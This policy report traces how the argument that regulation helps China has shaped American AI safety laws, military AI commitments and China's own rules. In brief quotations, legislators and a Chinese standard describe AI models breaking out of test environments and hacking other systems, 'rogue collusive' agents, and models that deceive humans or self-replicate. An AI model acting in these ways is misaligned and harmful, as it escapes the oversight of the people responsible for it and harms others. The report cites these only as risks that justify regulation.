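American technology companies and their allies have argued since at least 2018 that regulating them would help China win. They used this argument against California's AI safety bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. They also used it to support a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out in 2025. California and New York then adopted milder safety laws. President Trump has tried to override state AI laws by executive order. As of early December 2026, Congress has neither overridden the state laws nor passed a safety law for frontier models.

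### An argument older than ChatGPT

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made the China argument to the Senate in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If Congress restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In the same answer, he accepted that companies should get special consent before using such sensitive features. An Associated Press photograph of his notes showed that he had also prepared a China argument against breaking up Facebook. Congress passed no general privacy law afterwards, but it had not passed one before 2018 either.

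Sam Altman used a claim about China to seek government funding, when no safety rule was at stake. From 2017 onwards, he sought billions of dollars in federal money for OpenAI, warning intelligence officials that the company had to keep pace with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker*. When officials asked for his source, he answered "I've heard things", according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. OpenAI got its first billion from Microsoft instead.

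By March 2025, OpenAI was also using the rivalry to argue for lighter rules. Its comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. It cited China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Abiri quotes its warning about a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws, arguing that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome ones. The Action Plan, published that July, did discourage state regulation, but the administration already wanted lighter rules and may have needed little persuading.

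Some officials cited China to justify decisions that had already been made. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, then said R1 proved Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so R1 can't have been the reason for it.

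### Campaigns paid for by the industry

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, has been among the most active in making this argument. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance. The firm paid for stopsb1047.com, a website that urged Californians to lobby their representatives against SB 1047.

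Meta, Facebook's parent company, funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that in 2025 ran television and Facebook ads about the AI race. The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta also started two super PACs.

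Some campaigners also used China to discredit people who called for rules. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in 2026 with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Kelly said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Securitization theory predicts such attacks on critics' loyalty.

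Much of this history comes from a 2026 investigation by Transformer, a publication whose backers have an interest in the subject. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation focused on catastrophic risk. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. The ads, websites and testimony are on the public record, but a publication with different funding might have given more space to people who sincerely believe the China argument, though the article does acknowledge that they exist.

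The people interviewed for the article are specialists on China and technology policy, not legislators. Samm Sacks of New America said people should ask "who and what agendas does rivalry serve". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". They are well placed to judge whether the industry describes China accurately, but know less about why a particular governor or senator made a decision.

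### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. They would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The legislature passed the bill in August 2024.

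Andreessen Horowitz warned on its website that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist whose AI company had raised $230 million, instead argued that the bill would harm American innovation, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models because of their large implications for national security and competitiveness.

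Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He did not mention China in his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and attributed that lead to the state's universities, workers and intellectual freedom.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill regulated models according to their size and cost. In a passage quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, he warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill would impose strict standards on harmless uses of large models and might hold back innovation. He said he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications.

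The website and the veto message therefore share only a general concern about innovation. Newsom's complaint about small models suggests that China was not his motive, because a governor worried about losing to China would be unlikely to want the rules to cover more of them. He may have considered China without writing it down, but he had enough other reasons to veto the bill, since it threatened some of his state's most valuable companies and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Wiener replied in a statement from his office that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions and that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". California lost a safety provision, but the China argument had no traceable effect on the outcome.

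### The ten-year ban on state AI rules

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Abiri notes that supporters of the clause warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, had held a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race".

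The House vote is poor evidence that the argument persuaded anyone, because the clause was a small part of a huge bill that Republican leaders badly wanted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have opposed it.

In the Senate, Cruz had to connect the ban to the budget, so he made it a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Members of both parties opposed it. Forty state attorneys general had objected, as had 17 Republican governors, who wanted to keep their own laws on matters such as child safety and deepfakes. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose home state of Tennessee protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that had exceptions for such laws. She abandoned it a day later, saying that Congress should not block state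 protections until it had passed its own.

The Senate then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed. Senators could accept the idea of a race with China and still vote this way if they cared more about children, musicians and the powers of their own states, and the ban's supporters were offering no federal protections in exchange.

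Supporters tried again in November 2025, when Trump called for a single federal standard and warned that China would otherwise easily catch up. House leaders looked into adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but dropped the idea in early December.

### Two state laws that passed

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

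Both governors signed laws weaker than the original proposals. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's mandatory audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The New York legislature had passed a similar ban, but Hochul negotiated its removal as she brought the state's law closer to California's.

The China argument did not stop either law. Leading the Future made Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, its first target and argued that laws like his would help China win. Hochul signed the act anyway, and the milder terms made this easier, because a company that already publishes a safety policy can hardly claim that publishing one will make it lose the race. After his veto in California, Newsom had also asked experts, including Li, to recommend an approach, and Anthropic endorsed the new bill. The China argument may have helped weaken both laws,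 but general objections about cost and innovation could have weakened them without it.

### Overriding the states without Congress

On 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to pre-empt state AI laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Trump justified the order partly by arguing that the United States was in a race with adversaries, which American companies could win only without cumbersome regulation.

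This is the clearest case of a decision-maker using the rivalry framing himself, since Trump had made the same argument weeks before he signed the order. He had other reasons to sign. He disliked regulation in general, technology companies had lobbied hard, and he complained in the order that states were forcing ideological bias into AI models.

The White House then recommended in March 2026 that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

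Colorado replaced its AI law under federal pressure before any court had ruled on it. The 2024 law was mainly about discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over it. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based largely on giving people notice. EPIC said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Rivalry framing may have contributed to the change, since it helped to justify the task force. But Polis had doubts about the law when he first signed it, and Colorado had delayed it before Trump's order.

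Other states were less cautious. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment" and asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress has since moved away from pre-emption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's revised version of 19 November sets only a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte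 has not formally joined it.

Two stronger bills followed. Like Trahan's, they would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer newsletter, 2026).

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
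| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Must approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Can set safety standards and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The sponsors mostly present AI as a hazard. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy says that companies should show they have done their homework, and Beyer cites recent incidents and experts' warnings. None of them mentions China. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff similarly writes of developers losing control of "rogue collusive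 AI agents". He lists national security among the things that AI might disrupt, but does not present it as a contest with a rival.

Obernolte used both framings when he introduced the original FRONTIER Act, saying it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As a Republican who wanted audits and incident reports, he had good reason to present them as compatible with American leadership. The bill's limits on state laws would also have appealed to colleagues who saw those laws as a handicap.

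Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to TNW, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. The court test would depend on the risk, regardless of whether the US or China was ahead in AI. Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

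The SAFE AI Act is the most direct challenge to the China argument. Its regulator could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. A government that cared only about staying ahead would not want that power. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. The administration has relied on a voluntary accord with the companies.

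### Testing the argument itself

The argument could be correct whether or not it persuades legislators. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri leaves aside whether there is an AI race and tests the three premises of what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, which means giving up safety rules to win that race.

He doubts that deregulation can produce a durable lead, because AI is software and spreads quickly. His figures on the shrinking gap between American and Chinese systems compare the test scores of released models, so they are weak evidence against the view that a lead of a few months could be decisive. If that view is right, how much a rule harms the American lead depends on how much it slows developers down. Publishing a safety framework under SB 53 should take very little time away from research, while waiting for approval under the MONITOR Act could delay a release by weeks or months.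 Campaigners have nevertheless used the China argument against mild laws as well as strict ones.

The second premise is that regulation slows innovation substantially. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that companies report working more smoothly under well-designed ones, and that regulated markets attract investors. He cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The industry's best answer is that companies face many sets of rules at once. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, though most of those laws have nothing to do with frontier safety. It estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. A strict national law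 would also solve the problem of fragmentation as well as a lenient one would.

Abiri disputes the third premise, that racing without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. In the near term, he expects deregulation to leave the country more exposed to cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Later, models without safeguards could help small groups make biological weapons. Eventually, companies might deploy AGI that they can't control. These dangers would harm the country that deregulated as well as its rivals.

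Defenders of the Regulation Sacrifice can reply that American law does not bind Chinese developers. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model that could help make a virus, safeguards on American models would not protect anyone from it. And if American companies slowed down while Chinese ones did not, the most capable systems might come from developers that no American official could inspect. This is a serious objection to a long delay by one country alone. It is much less persuasive against requiring incident reports or tests, which would make an accident at an American company less likely whatever China did.

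### How often the argument decided the outcome

The China argument has been a constant presence in these contests, but its supporters have a mixed record:

| Decision | Who cited China | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | A campaign paid for by Andreessen Horowitz | Bill blocked, but the governor gave other reasons |
| Ban on state AI rules, 2025 | The ban's supporters in Congress | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
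| RAISE Act, 2025 | Leading the Future | Became law in a weaker form |
| Executive Order 14365, 2025 | Trump | Order signed; no state law repealed by Congress |

The China argument was most effective with Trump, who already believed it and could act alone. Senators were the least receptive, because they answered to governors, parents and musicians who wanted state protections and saw China as a distant concern. Public opinion may be weakening the argument further, as a Transformer poll found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

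The argument may have had more influence than these contests show, because they include only proposals that reached a vote or a signature. A legislator who expected a well-funded super PAC to call a bill a gift to China might have weakened it in advance or never written it. Bores's experience would have given others reason to worry. But this effect is hard to document, because unwritten bills leave no drafts, and hard to attribute to the China argument, because legislators could fear the super PAC's money whatever its advertisements were about.

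The next test of the China argument will come in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. Despite that argument, two states have already passed bills that require companies to publish documents, but no American legislature has yet enacted a law that would make the leading AI companies slow down.

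## Commitments on military AI

Armed forces compete with each other directly, so if rivalry makes governments refuse safety rules, the effect should be clearest in military AI. The United States has had internal rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, and no administration has repealed them. It has been less consistent about international rules. In 2023 it led a non-binding declaration on military AI, but in February 2026 it declined to sign a similar text. In November 2026 it opposed negotiations on a binding treaty, as did Russia.

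### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice chair. When Schmidt presented the final report in March 2021, he listed what the country needed "to win in AI", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

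The commission worked largely in private until the civil-liberties group EPIC sued it. Courts ruled in 2019 and 2020 that it had to release records and open its meetings. The released papers include a May 2019 slide presentation on China's technology industry, so the comparison with China was part of the commission's work almost two years before its final report. The papers contain much less about how the commissioners reached their views on weapons.

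The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) treated testing as a way to compete. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021) argued, in a chapter on "justified confidence", that commanders would not use unpredictable AI systems and Congress would not fund them. The commission therefore wanted the Pentagon to expand its testing.

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* also recommended discussing with Russia how AI affects crises, and opening a similar dialogue with China. The commissioners asked the government to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Moscow and Beijing. China made such a commitment in 2024. The commissioners feared that AI weapons could escalate a conflict that neither side wanted. Just Security lists the causes they identified, including system failures,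 unforeseen interactions between opposing systems, and fighting too fast to leave time for de-escalation.

But they rejected a ban on autonomous weapons. Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* quotes their draft: "Commitments from states such as Russia or China likely would be empty ones." The final report kept the phrase "likely would be empty ones." According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, they thought a treaty would keep these weapons only from the United States and its allies. They also believed that "properly designed and tested" autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war. Work had another reason, which did not depend on China. The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021) reports that he saw a "moral imperative" to explore such weapons because they might make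 fewer targeting mistakes than people do.

The commissioners wanted a nuclear commitment from China but not a ban on autonomous weapons. Distrust alone can't explain this, since both would be very hard to verify because an inspector can't easily tell whether software advises an officer or replaces one. But a country would lose more if its rival cheated on a ban. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons is sensible whatever China does, but an army that gave up autonomous drones while its rival kept them might lose battles.

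### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. An autonomous weapon, in its terms, is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The aim is to make failures less likely and less harmful, according to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision. Its main requirements are that:

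1. commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
2. the weapon has performed reliably in tests under realistic conditions;
3. it keeps to the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks for instructions;
4. trained operators can understand its controls and switch it off;
5. senior officials approve it before development and again before use, unless it is exempt.

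Some defensive weapons are exempt from senior approval. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the example of supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles or drones when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

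It's unclear whether anyone has ever used the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Breaking Defense reported a similar official statement and suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had granted waivers. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made the procedure clearer without adding major limits. The testing requirements probably matter more in practice, because they also apply to weapons that skip the review.

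Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said the revised directive on autonomy in weapon systems would help America remain "the global leader" in safety as well as in deploying new systems (Edwards, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive*). This is mild rivalry framing, but it can't explain why the rules exist, because a Pentagon working group under Paul Scharre had drafted them by 2012, well before competition with China dominated American AI policy.

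### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. His order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), relies heavily on rivalry framing. He accused competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. The deadline passed in early September, but according to ifeng's *US and Russia Reported to Have Weakened Safety Clauses in UN Talks on AI Weapons* (2026), the government had not published a new directive by late that month. None seems to have appeared since, so the 2023 version seems to be the latest public one.

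Trump kept the principle of testing, requiring military and intelligence AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and giving officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. Commentators disagreed about the memorandum's overall effect. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from governance to speed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to rights.

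Nguyen is right about what the memorandum requires, but EPIC has a point about what it repeals. Trump rescinded Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had listed forbidden uses of AI, including removing humans from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Congress had separately endorsed human action in carrying out such decisions, so that principle survives, but Biden's guidance also covered the information a president relies on.

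The memorandum also limits the safeguards that companies can impose. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". It labelled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Trump then told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. Rivalry with China isn't needed to explain why the Pentagon rejected these safety terms, because few defence ministries would let a supplier decide how they fight.

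### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final version that November. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing countries promised to review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train personnel, and test systems throughout their working lives. They also promised safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody checks whether countries comply.

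These promises resemble the Pentagon's own rules, so they required little change from Washington. The February version also called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions, but the final version omitted this for reasons that are unclear. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the declaration, but the June 2026 memorandum does not mention it.

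### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which are open to countries outside the American-led group. Support for the resulting texts has fallen:

| Summit | Governments present | Governments endorsing the text | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | At least 60 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
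| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 85 | 35 | No | No |

The Hague text was a general call for responsible use, which made it easy to sign. The organisers had not invited Russia, and Israel attended without signing. In Seoul, governments endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which included the nuclear clause missing from the final American declaration. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint, and gave no detailed reason. Two months later it agreed to a narrower nuclear commitment with Biden, so it may have objected to the blueprint's broader wording, or to joining an effort led by American allies.

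The A Coruña text contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. The United States had promised much the same in its own declaration, so the content probably doesn't explain why it refused to sign. The change of government is a better explanation, since the Trump administration had also rejected the Paris summit's statement a year earlier.

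Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described to Reuters how rivalry discourages governments from signing. He said they face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries stay free. The Netherlands signed anyway. Delegates also told Reuters that some countries hesitated because of tension between the United States and its European allies, which has little to do with fear of China or Russia.

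### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

In September 2026, an expert group met to finish a non-binding text that could have led to a treaty. *The Washington Post* found, from documents and three people familiar with the talks, that American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of several safeguards on the last day. According to ifeng's retelling, the deleted passages would have required that AI weapons work predictably and reliably and that governments consider ethics when using them. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the diplomats also removed a requirement for humans to review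 targets selected by AI. The two countries had each brought roughly ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

The convention's members then met from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Fifty countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had called for a strict mandate with a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The United States preferred to let each country impose its own controls under existing humanitarian law. It proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop after launch, which few armies would want.

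Magnus Løvold, who supports a treaty, gives a detailed account of the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). A clear majority first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text contained weaker alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol". At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both were gone. The members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which the Guardian said "may not carry any legal obligations" (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026)). According to The Science Diplomat, the experts have two years to draft it.

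Løvold blames both countries, but by his account Russia made the last and most damaging objections. Its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. So American support probably would not have been enough to get a treaty through a body that needs Russia's consent.

Rivalry also doesn't fully explain the American position. In December 2023, the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. In November 2025, it voted against a similar one, as did Russia. Both Biden and Trump saw China as the main competitor, so something else must have changed. According to ifeng, the East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, attributes the cooperation between Washington and Moscow to the Trump administration's scepticism of international oversight of AI and Russia's distrust of Western-led rules.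 France and Germany, which have good reason to fear Russia, still wanted binding negotiations.

Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with landmines in 1997. It would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, but it would set limits for the countries that signed.

### Why armies might test weapons but refuse limits

One view is that rivalry blocks shared limits but does not affect internal testing. A drone that attacks its own side or fails in battle helps the enemy, so an army benefits from testing it even if no other army does the same. A limit on what drones may do makes an army less effective, so the army will accept it more readily if its enemy does too.

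The American record in 2026 fits this view well. In June, Trump ordered federal agencies to use reliable AI, but in September his diplomats helped delete a requirement for reliable AI from a text meant for every country. They evidently objected to making reliability an international standard, since it was already American policy.

An army's self-interest doesn't protect every safety provision. Commanders have strong reasons to find faults that would kill their own soldiers. Having a person check each target also protects civilians on the other side, but it slows the attack, so a commander under pressure may be tempted to skip it.

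The Trump administration has not fully protected internal testing either. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office from 94 to about 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. In a January 2026 AI strategy aimed at military dominance, he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that he issued guidance in November 2026 to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Faster approval need not mean less testing, but an office with half the staff must check fewer weapons or check them less thoroughly.

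The January strategy is the most direct evidence that rivalry can weaken safety within the military, because Hegseth explicitly weighed speed against alignment and chose speed. The staff cuts are weaker evidence, since he was also shrinking other parts of the department to save money. The formal testing rules have survived, but they work only if commanders wait for the results and there are enough people to run the tests.

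## How rivalry with the United States has shaped China's AI safety rules

China has had binding rules on AI since 2022, mostly to control what people see online. Regulators softened their 2023 rules on chatbots while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with American ones. The government is still preparing a general AI law, which observers had expected in draft by late 2024. It has also issued non-binding guidance on catastrophic risks and founded an international AI organisation in Shanghai. Competition with the United States probably influenced most of these decisions, but so did a weak economy and the Communist Party's determination to stay in control.

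### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". An official who promises better AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that escapes human control, a hacker, or a chatbot that criticises the Party. Translators render the word inconsistently. CSET's translation of a draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, renders it in the title once as "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". The translators noted that the standard mainly concerns content the Party dislikes, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) used "security" for a white paper that discusses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Stephen Hawking, subjects an English reader would expect under "safety".

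A single document can cover all these meanings. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a technical standard from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards. The standard warns developers about models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify" and about content that "violates core Socialist values".

The Chinese term *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so careful readers can reach opposite conclusions. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urged caution. It cited as an example of "imagined convergence" a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), apparently describing the same pledge, found it substantially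 similar to what companies around the world had promised in Seoul. The only way to tell whether a Chinese *anquan* rule is a safety provision is to look at the harms it covers.

### Looser rules when China feels behind

Carnegie's history of Chinese AI policy describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders put growth first when they think their country is behind in technology and tighten control when they feel strong.

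The State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 began a period of heavy investment and little regulation. Carnegie attributes the limited regulation to a belief that China had to develop quickly to stay competitive. But the lack of rules is weak evidence that rivalry kept China from adopting them, because the technology was new and few countries had rules for it. The plan also called for preliminary legal and ethical frameworks by 2025, according to Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*.

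By 2020, many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up, particularly in facial recognition. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, then wrote binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. It worried that personalised feeds would displace official news and faked videos would mislead people.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence, a month after the first American chip controls. The CAC still published a very strict draft regulation on generative AI in April 2023, but the final version that July was much milder. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compared the two:

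| | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must ensure it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must "take effective measures to improve" its quality |
| Illegal output | Companies must prevent the model from producing it again within three months | Companies must stop it, remove it and report it |
| Serious violations | Suspension or termination of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension of the service, with no fines |
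| Research and internal use | Unclear | Exempt if the public has no access |

Although weaker in some respects, the final text also covered foreign services available to the Chinese public and let the CAC ask other agencies to block them.

Carnegie attributes the changes partly to competition. In late 2022 the chip controls seemed to threaten the survival of Chinese AI, although stockpiles and Nvidia's modified chips later softened their effect. The economy was also in trouble, with growth down to 3.1 percent in 2022 and youth unemployment at 21.3 percent the following June. Baidu, which was testing its own chatbot, lobbied against the draft, and Chinese scholars suggested specific amendments. Part of the draft was also unworkable, since nobody can guarantee that everything in a huge collection of internet text is true. Regulators would probably have had to change that part even if the United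 States had no AI industry.

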